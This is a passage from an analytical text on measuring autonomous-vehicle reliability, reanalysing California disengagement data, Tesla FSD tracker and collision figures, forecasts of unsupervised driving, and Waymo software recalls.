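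Min and colleagues compared four shapes for that baseline. The Weibull version is a power law in calendar time instead of miles. In the Gompertz version, the cumulative count follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. In the Musa-Okumoto model, which comes from software testing, the cumulative count grows like a logarithm, so failures become rarer but never stop. The fourth version uses splines, smooth pieces of curve joined together, which can follow the data without a fixed formula. The study found reliability growth at some of the companies.

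In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) reanalysed the same data with the log-linear model. They grouped the 479 disengagements by company and month and estimated a slope for each company, accounting for its monthly mileage. Hong worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent check.

The reanalysis shows why the uncertainty needs care. Monthly counts often vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts, for instance because a company spends one month on a difficult new route. Pan and colleagues measured this extra variation, which statisticians call *overdispersion*, with

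φ = Σ (y − μ)²/μ ÷ degrees of freedom

where y is a month's count, μ is the count the model expects, and the degrees of freedom are the number of months minus the number of fitted constants. If chance alone is at work, φ is about 1. It was 1.1 for Cruise and Zoox, 2.0 for Waymo and 3.0 for Pony.ai. Multiplying the standard error of each slope by √φ allows for the extra variation.

The table converts Pan and colleagues' monthly slopes into yearly changes.

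| Company | Disengagements | Approximate miles | Rate per million miles | Yearly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 83 | −22% | −47% to +13% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 120 | −58% | −68% to −44% |
| Pony.ai | 43 | 190,000 | 225 | −83% | −94% to −53% |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 593 | +10% | −36% to +89% |

Cruise and Pony.ai improved, and their intervals still exclude zero after the correction. The Pony.ai result is less secure than Cruise's because it is based on 43 events, fewer than two a month, which is very few for estimating both a slope and φ.

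Waymo's slope was −0.021 a month. The decline was almost significant with the original standard error of 0.011, but the correction raised the error to 0.016. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course was to keep monitoring rather than report progress. That seems right, but Waymo may still have been improving. With a standard error of 0.016, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a slope of −0.045, or a fall of about 42% a year. It could easily have missed a fall of 20% or 30%.

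A slower yearly decline at Waymo would also be compatible with equally fast learning per mile. Waymo had the lowest rate of the four and a long history of testing, so another million miles increased its total by a smaller proportion than at a newer company. Under a power law, its rate should fall more slowly.

Cruise's decline looks too steep for miles alone to explain. Its rate fell by a factor of about 5.6 over the two years. At a = 0.3, total miles would have had to grow 317-fold. Cruise drove about 1.3 million miles in the period, so its starting total would have been only about 4,000. Even at a = 0.5, it would have been only about 42,000. Either Cruise's exponent was much higher than those in the laboratory studies, or new software designs, more engineers or changes in reporting accounted for much of the decline.

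### Incidents per test mile

In a newer study, Abraham and colleagues used incidents from their media-based database rather than disengagements, and divided them by the autonomous miles that companies reported to the DMV between December 2020 and November 2024. The number of incidents stayed almost flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. The p-value was 0.274, which means that if there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this large about 27% of the time.

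Abraham and colleagues nevertheless say that the trend is declining and that growth in deployment, rather than increasing risk, drives the number of incidents. Their estimate suggests this, but the evidence is too weak to establish it. Their model also fits a straight line to monthly rates, which would eventually predict a negative number of incidents. A log-linear model for the counts would avoid this and give less weight to months with few miles.

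The mileage is also a problem because media reports cover robotaxis in commercial service, while the DMV's annual mileage totals cover only testing. As Waymo's commercial service grew, the rates could include its incidents but not its miles. This would raise the later rates and hide part of any real decline. The incident count is also questionable, since the monthly number of media incidents had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of collisions that companies had to report to the state.

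### How far to trust a projection

Suppose an analyst does obtain a convincing power law and wants to know how many more miles a company needs. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, works through an example. Perrone, who runs a self-driving company, starts with a coefficient of 0.01 fatal failures per mile, assumes two deaths in each, and sets a target of one death per 100 million miles. The death rate therefore has to fall by a factor of 2 million, and the required distance is

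D = (2,000,000)^(1/a)

At a = 0.5, this distance is 4 × 10^12 miles, a little more than Americans drive in a year. At a = 0.3, it is about 10^21 miles, which would take Americans over 300 million years to drive.

Small errors in *a* matter so much here because the projection extends so far. For each reduction in the failure rate, the table shows the miles required as a multiple of the starting miles.

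| Reduction in failure rate | a = 0.3 | a = 0.4 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 times | 2,200 | 320 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 10 billion | 32 million | 1 million |
| 2 million times | 10^21 | 6 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^12 |

The difference between 0.3 and 0.5 changes the answer by a factor of 2.5 for a halving and by a factor of 250 million for Perrone's target.

Perrone's example shows how sensitive the forecast is, but it is not useful as a forecast. He assumed these exponents instead of fitting them to data, and his starting rate makes the example far too pessimistic for robotaxis. With his numbers and a = 0.5, a fleet that had driven Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have caused about 660 deaths, whereas Waymo's record contains three crashes with a serious injury or death.

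Fitting the exponent, a, to real data would still leave a wide range of plausible values. Suppose a company has recorded every failure since its first mile, and the total is 224, as many as Waymo had in the two-year study. In the power-law model, the standard error of a is about (1 − a)/√n, where n is the number of failures. If the estimate is 0.3 and the counts vary as much as Waymo's did, the 95% interval for a runs from about 0.17 to 0.43. To cut its failure rate tenfold, the company might therefore need anywhere from 200 to 800,000 times its present miles.

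### Why the count can fall without better software

These intervals cover only statistical uncertainty. They are calculated as if a disengagement meant the same thing throughout, but the old rule left companies plenty of room to decide what counted as one. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* notes that one company might report an event while another leaves out a nearly identical one. The California DMV's own *Final Statement of Reasons* says the rule required companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the text of the rule covers only failures and takeovers needed for safety.

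If a company gradually changes which takeovers it reports, its car can appear to become more reliable. A company that reported every takeover at the start of a two-year period and only 60% of them by the end would show a monthly slope of about −0.021 even if the car had not improved, which is enough to account for all of Waymo's estimated decline. Nothing suggests that Waymo did this, but the published counts are not enough to rule it out.

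Disengagement counts also depend on the test drivers. An experienced driver may let the car finish an awkward manoeuvre that a new driver would interrupt, so a company that hires many new drivers may report more disengagements. Engineers sometimes disengage on purpose to check a system. Bosch's first report had 625 disengagements in 942 miles, about 8,000 times Waymo's later rate per mile, but that ratio is not a reasonable measure of how much worse Bosch's cars drove.

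Companies also move testing to harder roads as a system improves, which can hide progress. California's reports give the type of road for each disengagement, but they give only each car's total monthly miles, not its miles on each type of road. Without that breakdown, there is no way to calculate separate rates for streets and freeways from the reports, or to correct for a change in the mix of driving.

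Driverless testing distorts the totals in the other direction because nobody is in the car to take over. Juliussen (2024), in *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023*, says companies report few driverless disengagements, all caused by hardware or software problems. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* reports 552,895 driverless miles in the year to November 2024, or 12% of all test miles. The next year there were 4.19 million, nearly half of the total. If cars with a driver had the same disengagement rate in both years and driverless cars had none, the combined rate would fall by about 39%.

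Analysts can avoid that error by leaving out the driverless miles, but they lose the data on the company's most mature software. The remaining miles are those for which the company still wants a human in the seat, perhaps because the software is experimental or the city is new. So a successful company's reported disengagement rate could rise even while its commercial service becomes safer.

Every disengagement also has the same weight, however serious it is. The State Assembly's briefing describes a Pony.ai test car whose software shut down in October 2021 because of tiny rounding discrepancies. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds. That shutdown counts the same as a cautious driver taking over at walking pace. A dangerous manoeuvre may lead to no disengagement at all if the driver doesn't notice it, or notices too late to intervene.

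### What the series can still show

The DMV says that the reports were not designed for comparing companies, and differences in roads, drivers and reporting are good reasons not to use them that way. Comparing one company with its own recent past is safer, particularly when the change is large. If reporting alone explained Cruise's estimated decline, the company would have had to stop reporting about four in five disengagements within two years. Even for the smallest decline in the interval, it would have had to leave out about seven in ten. Some of the decline may well come from reporting or easier roads, but it is hard to believe that all of it does.

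The reports are therefore reasonable evidence that at least one developer improved quickly during early testing with safety drivers, but they don't show that this pace continued into driverless service. In October 2023, after another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, the car stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. No one could have predicted from the fall in Cruise's disengagements between 2017 and 2019 how the car would behave in that situation without a driver.

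The written descriptions in the reports may be more useful than the totals. An analyst could sort them by cause and check, for example, whether perception failures made up a smaller share of a company's disengagements after a new release. Calculating these shares doesn't require knowing how many miles the company drove on each type of road, though their accuracy still depends on how consistently the company describes its failures.

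California's new measures leave out different events. A system failure must involve a malfunction, so a takeover may no longer count if the planner was fully working but misjudged a gap. Hard-braking reports could catch some of those errors. They cover any braking that cuts a car's speed by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more. This threshold leaves much less to a driver's or a company's judgement. It applies to tests with and without a driver, but not to cars in commercial service, which do most of Waymo's driving.

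## Reading drivers' interventions in supervised cars

Tesla's customers drove about 35 million miles a day with Full Self-Driving (FSD) in August 2026, according to *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* (2026), an article by Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories. That is more than California's test fleets drove in the three years to November 2025. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system, so the human remains responsible.

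Every takeover by one of these drivers may be a sign of an error. Tesla evidently counts takeovers, because its 2024 progress updates mentioned improvements such as "4x". But it has never published the distances driven between takeovers, which Electrek criticized in *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data*. Journalists, investors and METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, therefore rely on figures that volunteers collect.

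### How the volunteer tracker works

Elias Martinez, one of the earliest FSD testers, runs the FSD Community Tracker. Contributors log problems on the car's screen during a trip and upload them later (Hetzner, 2025, *‘Elon is gambling’*). The site recognises its top contributors each week.

The tracker counts a disengagement when the driver has to turn the wheel, brake, or press the accelerator hard because the car is doing something wrong. A disengagement is *critical* if safety was at stake, for instance because the car was about to hit something, run a red light or drive on the wrong side of the road. It is non-critical if the car chose the wrong lane or merged badly. The tracker calls a light tap on the accelerator an "intervention" and doesn't count it as a disengagement. Tesla and most journalists use "intervention" for takeovers too, so intervention figures from different sources may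 cover different events.

As with California's test drivers, the count depends on how soon people take over, but the tracker's volunteers have no employer to instruct them.

### The figures by version

The tracker's main measure is miles driven per critical disengagement. The table lists the combined figures, which include highways, separately from the city figures.

| FSD version | Miles of data | Combined miles per critical disengagement | City miles per critical disengagement |
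|---|---|---|---|
| v12.5 | – | 183 | – |
| Early v13, February 2025 | about 15,000 | 489 | – |
| v13.2.9, 2025 | 40,000 | 342 | – |
| Other v13.2 releases, 2025 | over 50,000 | over 500 | – |
| Early v14, October 2025 | over 4,000 | 732 | – |
| v14.1, later figure | – | 9,263 | 4,109 |
| v14.2 | – | 1,642 | 809, later 696 |
| v14.3, mid-2026 | – | 1,750 | 853 |

Some of these figures are based on very few events. The 489 miles per critical disengagement that Electrek reported for early v13 implies only about 31 disengagements, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 340 to 710 miles. The later fall to 342 miles in v13.2.9 is harder to attribute to chance, because its rate of critical disengagements was 1.46 times that of the other v13.2 releases, with an interval from 1.12 to 1.91. But one driver who passes the same badly marked junction every morning can log the same fault many times. If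 the counts varied as much as Waymo's did in California, the interval would only just exclude no change.

Separating city from highway driving matters even more. In January 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, shared a chart from the tracker on which highway miles per critical disengagement rose from 85 to 724 between v12.5 and v13.2, and called it "exponential improvement". Hetzner (2025) points out in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* that the city figure rose only from 21 to 40. A 2026 copy of the tracker's data gives much longer city distances, but they also less than doubled, from 129 to 217 miles.

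Tesla used hand-written rules on highways until late September 2024, when it switched to the kind of neural network it already used in cities. The v12.5 average included miles from before the switch, so most of the jump probably came from this single design change. The highway figure also fell from 723 to 624 miles once the v13 sample had nearly doubled. Two points can't establish an exponential trend, because a straight line fits them just as well.

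### The spike and fall in version 14

Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* put early v14 at 732 miles per critical disengagement, which implies about six such disengagements and a confidence interval of roughly 340 to 2,000 miles. The tracker later showed 4,109 city miles for v14.1, then 809 for v14.2. One stock analyst took this drop of about 80% as evidence that the system was quickly becoming much less safe.

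The software may have become worse, but the drivers contributing data also changed. Tesla gave v14.1 only to early-access users, then released v14.2 to every North American car with its newer computer, Hardware 4, and offered a 30-day free trial. The high figure for v14.1 may also have been due to chance, because a new version has few recorded miles and one more critical disengagement can halve its average.

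A 2026 reanalysis of the tracker's data tested all three explanations. To see whether newcomers had lowered the average, it compared all contributors with those who had driven at least 50 miles. The two groups' shares of drives without a critical disengagement differed by no more than half a percentage point for any version, so the reanalysis rejected this explanation. To test the software, it compared results on v13 and v14 for the 17 people with usable records for both. Their average share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 points, and 12 of the 17 did at least as well on v14 as on v13. The reanalysis concluded that the v14.1 figure was a chance result from a small group of early users and that v14.2 was not a step backwards.

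That conclusion may be right, but the tests are weaker than they look. Here are the same data as drives *with* a critical disengagement:

| FSD version | Contributors with at least 50 miles | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| v12.5 | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| v13.2 | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| v14.1 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| v14.2 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| v14.3 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

According to the reanalysis, the share of successful drives barely changed between v14.1 and v14.2, falling from 99.8% to 98.9%. But the share of failed drives rose more than fivefold, from 0.2% to 1.1%, which matches the fall in combined miles from 9,263 to 1,642. A success rate close to 100% makes large changes in the failure rate hard to see, which is why Karpathy counts in nines.

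Including contributors with under 50 miles also triples v14.1's failure share, from 0.2% to 0.6%. The figures for the other versions imply drives of about 18 miles. At that length, 0.6% would mean one critical disengagement about every 3,000 miles rather than every 9,263. Among all contributors, the rise from v14.1 to v14.2 is less than twofold.

The test with 17 people compares v13 with v14, so it can't show whether v14.2 was worse than v14.1. It also leaves out anyone who had no critical disengagement on one of the versions, so it excludes many of the people for whom v14 worked best.

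The reanalysis describes its interval for v14.1 as extremely wide, but the limits it plots are 9,138 and 9,388 miles. An interval that narrow would need about 21,000 critical disengagements and nearly 200 million miles. The whole tracker holds only hundreds of thousands of miles, which is far too small a sample, so the true uncertainty must be far larger.

Chance also can't explain the difference between Electrek's figure of 732 miles per critical disengagement for v14.1 and the later spike to 9,263. After six critical disengagements in roughly the first 4,400 miles, v14.1 would have needed another 51,000 miles without one to reach the higher average. At v14.2's rate, drivers would have logged about 31 over that distance. Either the later figure leaves out some contributors included in the earlier one, or someone reclassified events in between.

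The v14.1 figure is best ignored. The combined distance grew from 444 miles in v13.2 to 1,642 in v14.2, a factor of 3.7, and the city distance grew by a factor of 3.2. This is a large improvement, even if a change in contributors accounts for part of it.

Drivers' habits may also have changed. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla FSD v14.2 Introduces Self-Driving Stats and Smarter Pre-Drive Controls* reports that with v14.2, Tesla began showing owners what share of their miles they drive with FSD. The update also added a counter of consecutive miles without an intervention. A driver with 3,000 miles on the counter has a reason not to intervene over a small mistake. Fewer interventions would make v14.2 look better, so this can't explain the fall from v14.1, but it could explain some of the gain over v13.

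In v14.3, the share of drives with any disengagement rose from 17% to 36%, while the share with a critical disengagement stayed at about 1%. The reanalysis attributes the rise to a fault in v14.3.2. That release also introduced structured logging of the reasons for disengagements, which might have led drivers to record more disengagements.

### Promised and measured gains

Tesla said that v13 would go five to six times as far between necessary interventions as v12.5. Electrek's figures show a gain of 2.7 times, with an interval of 1.9 to 3.9 if the v12.5 average is treated as exact. The gain was 1.6 times in the 2026 copy of the tracker's data, which puts v12.5 at 273 combined miles. Tesla may have used a different definition or compared v13 with a different earlier release, but nobody outside the company can check without the underlying distances.

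Critics have also misjudged the pace of improvement. Electrek expected v14 to go 800 to 1,200 miles between interventions and called the first figure, 732 miles, disappointing. As more data came in, v14.2 and v14.3 both passed 1,600 miles.

### The 25,000 miles of August 2026

Basenor also reports that on 10 August 2026 Tesla highlighted a distance of over 25,000 miles between driver interventions. The article presents this as a reliability figure for the whole system, but the only source it lists is a post on X about total mileage. The figure is almost certainly one driver's record rather than a fleet average. Another article from the same seller, *Tesla FSD Hits 100,000 Miles for One Owner* (2026), credits the 25,000 miles to a single owner, David Moss, as does Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Owner Sets New Record* (2026), which is dated 10 August.

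A driver can go 25,000 miles without intervening even if the average distance between interventions is much lower. If a car averages L miles between interventions at a constant rate, the probability of driving 25,000 miles without one is e^(−25,000/L). At L = 2,700, this is about one in 10,000, so if 10,000 owners had each driven 25,000 miles, at least one would probably have had no interventions. About 1.5 million people use FSD every month, though most drive too little for such a streak.

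Moss's streak also depended on what he was willing to tolerate. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* explains that a streak ends when the driver takes over while FSD is operating, but not when the car returns control at its destination. One of Moss's videos shows the car hitting a large pothole and passing a do-not-enter sign. Other owners preserve their streaks in ways such as unbuckling the seat belt to make the car pull over, or pressing the park button, reportedly even at highway speed. A contributor to the volunteer tracker would probably have logged some of these events as disengagements.

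Tesla encourages people to mistake a record for an average. Its *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) presents a 2,700-mile drive from the same owner's streak as a demonstration of the system's reliability, but the drive shows only that such a trip is possible.

### Tesla's collision figures

Tesla does publish collision data. Its best-known claim is that drivers using FSD have one major collision every 5.3 million miles, compared with one every 660,000 for the average American driver, an eightfold difference (Asianet Newsable, *Tesla Customers Drive Over 8B Miles With FSD*). A better source is Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies it prepared to win approval in Europe. It gives collision counts and miles by road type, after an audit with the Dutch vehicle authority.

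A collision counts as *major* in these data if it deploys an airbag or a similar restraint. Tesla attributes it to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, whereas the federal reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over because FSD is mishandling a situation and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.

The collision data show that the eightfold difference comes mostly from Tesla's choice of comparison group. From January to October 2025, North American cars with Hardware 4 had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion FSD miles, or one every 5.0 million. People driving Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic braking, had one every 2.0 million, which reduces FSD's advantage to about 2.5 times. A larger share of FSD miles are also on highways, where collisions are rarer. At the manual drivers' rates for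 each type of road, the FSD miles would have produced about 753 major collisions, about twice the actual number.

Even this may be too generous to FSD, because drivers choose when to use it. If they switch it off in heavy snow or near roadworks, the hardest miles are counted as manual driving. Tesla acknowledges that it can't correct for traffic, weather or time of day in its fleet-wide studies.

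For the rate of improvement, the comparison between years is more useful, as long as drivers' choices stayed about the same. These are the major collisions with FSD from January to October of each year:

| Type of road | 2024 rate per million miles (collisions) | 2025 rate per million miles (collisions) | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.101 (29) | 0.118 (142) | 1.17 | 0.79–1.75 |
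| Arterial | 0.241 (10) | 0.144 (29) | 0.60 | 0.29–1.23 |
| Urban collector | 0.672 (53) | 0.383 (162) | 0.57 | 0.42–0.78 |
| Local access | 1.039 (14) | 0.597 (49) | 0.57 | 0.32–1.04 |

The strongest evidence of improvement comes from urban collectors, the busier streets within a town. The collision rate there fell by 43%, while the rate for people driving Teslas with active safety features on the same kind of road fell by 2%. If the fall continued at that pace, the distance between collisions would double about every 15 months.

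Over all roads, the raw rate fell by 20%, but this understates the change because customers did more of their driving off the highway in 2025. If each type of road had kept its 2024 rate, there would have been about 539 major collisions in 2025 instead of 382. The ratio of actual to expected collisions is 0.71, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.88, which corresponds to a doubling time of about two years. Unlike Waymo's injury record, this record is large enough to establish an improvement, though only for the car and its driver together.

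Tesla's quarterly figures also show when the collision rate fell. On urban collectors, there were 0.92 major collisions per million FSD miles in the first half of 2024 and 0.50 from July to October. In 2025, after v13 arrived, the rate was 0.38. That is 0.77 times the previous rate, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.19. On the tracker, the rate of critical disengagements in cities fell by about 41% between v12.5 and v13.2. The collision data are consistent with a fall of that size, but also with no improvement from v13.

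### Why a disengagement is not a collision

Tesla's tests in six European cities show how much a system's apparent performance depends on the unit used to report failures. Between June and November 2025, safety drivers repeatedly drove fixed routes chosen for their difficulty, and Tesla counted a failure whenever the driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or legal. The car failed at 7.1% of stop signs and 2.5% of traffic lights. Multiplying the length of each route by the number of runs gives about 14,000 miles, so the 846 failures at traffic lights alone amount to about one every 17 miles. Tesla also reports no safety-critical events, which is compatible with these failures because the drivers intervened before anything worse happened.

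To convert disengagements into collisions, let d be the average distance between critical disengagements, and p the share of them that would have ended in a collision if the driver had done nothing. Without a driver, the car would have a collision about every

d / p miles

ignoring those that drivers now fail to prevent. At 1,750 miles per critical disengagement, this gives a collision every 17,500 miles if p is 10%, and every 175,000 if p is 1%. Nobody has published a value of p for FSD. It may also change between versions, because engineers might remove the harmless errors first or the dangerous ones.

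The reanalysis of the tracker divides Tesla's 5.3 million miles per major collision by 1,950 miles per critical disengagement and gets about 2,700 disengagements per crash. This ratio gives no information about p, because it counts crashes that happened despite supervision, while p concerns crashes that supervision prevented.

### The robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis should provide more direct evidence, but their public record is short. Sina Auto's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026) reports 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles in Austin up to February 2026, which it estimates is roughly four times the human rate. This is 17.5 crashes per million miles, with an interval from about 10 to 29. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo has about 6 reported collisions per million miles in California.

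The comparison with humans is doubtful because human drivers report far fewer of their minor crashes. The comparison with Waymo is better but still rough, because the two fleets drive in different places. Tesla compares poorly with Waymo even though it had a human monitor in each car for at least part of this period. In July 2025, according to Hetzner, one of these monitors had to stop a robotaxi that had missed a railway crossing as a train approached.

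More than a year later, a customer said his car had failed to stop at an active crossing while running v14.3.7 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). Two anecdotes don't give a rate, but they illustrate how a dangerous error can persist through several versions while average performance improves.

The 14 crashes are weak evidence about the driverless service that Tesla was expanding in late 2026, because they all happened by February and most of the early miles were driven with a monitor aboard. SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (2026) notes that customers' cars were still at Level 2 in September.

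### How long until 700,000 miles

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of FSD, has said that unsupervised driving requires the distance between critical interventions to match the human distance between collisions. Electrek puts the human figure at 700,000 miles, citing NHTSA. The time needed to get there is

years = log₂(700,000 / d) × doubling time in years

The tracker's data support both a slow and a fast doubling time. Its combined figure rose from 128 miles in early 2022 to 489 in February 2025, doubling about every 19 months. It then doubled every five to nine months between v13 in 2025 and v14.3 in mid-2026, depending on which v13 figure one starts from. The table uses 20 months for the slow doubling time and six months for the fast one.

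| Starting distance | Doublings needed | Years at 20 months | Years at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 489 miles (February 2025) | 10.5 | 17.5 | 5.2 |
| 1,750 miles (mid-2026) | 8.6 | 14.4 | 4.3 |
| 25,000 miles (one owner's streak) | 4.8 | 8.0 | 2.4 |

Starting from 1,750 miles, Tesla would reach the target in late 2030 at the fast pace and around the end of 2040 at the slow one. As the last row shows, mistaking a record for an average overstates progress by 3.8 doublings, or more than six years at the slow pace.

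The target is uncertain. Comparing critical disengagements directly with collisions means assuming that p is 100%, which is surely too strict, since many cars that run a red light hit nothing. If p were 10%, a distance of 70,000 miles would be enough, and 5.3 doublings would remain. If p were 1%, two doublings would remain, which would take about three years at 20 months per doubling or one year at six months. The 700,000 miles are also questionable, because the national totals for 2022 imply one crashed vehicle about every 300,000 miles. Using 300,000 miles instead removes another 1.2 doublings.

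A company might also remove the driver much earlier if it operates in a small area and provides remote help. Electrek suggests that 10,000 to 20,000 miles between disengagements could be enough. Waymo reported 17,311 in California in 2023, but its trained test drivers followed different rules from Tesla's volunteers.

The reanalysis projects that by around 2031, with a range from 2030 to 2033, FSD will reach the level Waymo had before it removed safety drivers, estimated at about 48,000 combined miles. That range is too narrow for a line fitted to six points. The reanalysis's own 90% interval for the distance spans a factor of about 100 by 2032, which is more than six years of progress at its estimated doubling time of roughly a year. It also dates v13.2.9 to mid-2024, but Tesla released that version in May 2025.

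### What Tesla forecast and what happened

Company forecasts may also help predict timing. The table lists Musk's main forecasts, taken from Hetzner's two articles, Electrek, and Particle.news' *Tesla’s FSD Supervised Fleet Tops 10 Billion Miles, Hitting Musk’s Data Target*.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | No robotaxi service until June 2025 |
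| January 2025 | Unsupervised FSD in Texas that year | Robotaxis in Austin from June, with human monitors at first |
| May 2025 | 10,000 robotaxis theoretically possible on the first day | About 10 |
| October 2025 | Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars by the end of the year | Still supervised in September 2026 |
| January 2026 | About 10 billion miles needed for safe unsupervised driving | Fleet passed 10 billion by May 2026; customer release no earlier than the fourth quarter |

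Every forecast that can be checked so far was too optimistic, some by years. Musk has strong reasons to be optimistic in public, because FSD is one of the main justifications for Tesla's market value, which was $1.3 trillion in January 2025. But missed dates don't imply slow progress. The distance between critical disengagements grew several times over while Tesla was missing its dates for 2025. The forecasts failed largely because the starting point was so low. If a system needs a takeover every few hundred miles, that distance can double several times and the system can still need a driver.

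The 10-billion-mile threshold is based on the idea that more miles make the system more reliable. Yearly FSD miles rose from about 6 million in 2021 to 4.25 billion in 2025, according to Teslarati. If the tracker's combined figures followed a power law in total miles, the exponent would be about 0.2 between early 2022 and early 2025, and about 1.0 from then until mid-2026. A fivefold change in the exponent means that something other than mileage, perhaps new designs, better computers or different contributors, caused much of the change in the figures. Total mileage is therefore a poor predictor of when Tesla can remove the driver.

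## Faults that appear after deployment and how they are repaired

A fleet's crash rate can fall while its cars keep making the same dangerous mistake. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports that California banned the company's cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" because they had again driven into construction zones. The article also includes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, in which Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not add to its crash rate.

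### Six faults in Waymo's fleet

When a company decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it files a recall with NHTSA. A robotaxi recall rarely requires a garage visit. Waymo owns its cars and sends them new software, sometimes months before it files. The number of cars in a recall is a poor measure of how serious the fault is, since a software fault usually affects the whole fleet. Waymo's recalls grew from 1,212 cars in May 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026 mainly because the fleet grew.

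The table combines recall filings, investigation files and press reports. The mileages are estimates based on Waymo's published totals.

| Fault | First known event | Driverless miles by then | Fix complete | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | about 1 million | 26 December 2024 | None listed in the recall filing |
| Passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | about 125 million | 17 November 2025 | Yes, into 2026 |
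| Stalling in a power failure | December 2025 | nearly 170 million | – | – |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | about 225 million | 29 June 2026 | 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November 2026 |
| Entering flooded fast roads | 20 April 2026 | about 230 million | Restrictions the same day; software fix still in development in May | Service paused in two states in May |
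| Forgetting a traffic officer's signal | 8 May 2026 | about 240 million | 6 November 2026 | Too early to tell |

The fault behind the collisions with gates and chains comes closest to having been fully repaired. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 such collisions over two years, none with injuries. Waymo attributes them to how its software detected or responded to the barriers, so perception and planning may both have been at fault. Its engineers were already working on the problem when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, but the release that completed the repair did not reach every car until late December.

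Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that time, so it hit a gate or chain roughly once every 3 million miles. By the rule of three, a little over 9 million miles without another such collision would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Waymo had driven about 30 million more miles by the time it filed the recall in May 2025. The filing mentions no collision after 11 December 2024, which is encouraging, but it doesn't state that there were none.

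### What went wrong around school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars normally did so, and they already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these two behaviors came into conflict after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions.

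A car would still stop or slow for the bus. In some encounters, the new predictions then caused the software to classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the older feature made the car drive on past the stop arm. Engineers call this a *regression*, meaning that a new version does worse at something the previous version could do.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo in Atlanta stopped at a school bus that day, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to send an urgent update rather than wait for its next regular release, and it updated every car between 5 and 17 November. The update made staying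 stopped for a bus with flashing lights a higher priority than keeping out of the way, and changed other behavior around school buses.

The repair therefore took 56 days from the first known event. Waymo knew of 12 police citations over that time and no collisions.

### Why the violations continued

The Austin school district reported another violation on 1 December, two weeks after the update reached every car, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The district also reported five in November, though some may have happened before the update was complete.

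A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes how an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

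The software had done the right thing until it received the wrong answer. Several errors can cause a car to pass a stopped school bus, and the November update mainly addressed one of them, in which the car is trying to get out of the bus's way. This car wasn't doing that, so the update could not have prevented the violation. A child crossing the road would have been in the same danger whichever error was the cause.

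In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour significantly and had received no citations since March 2026. Both can be true if the fault took several more months to repair. Citations also depend on police and school cameras, and most school buses stop running in summer.

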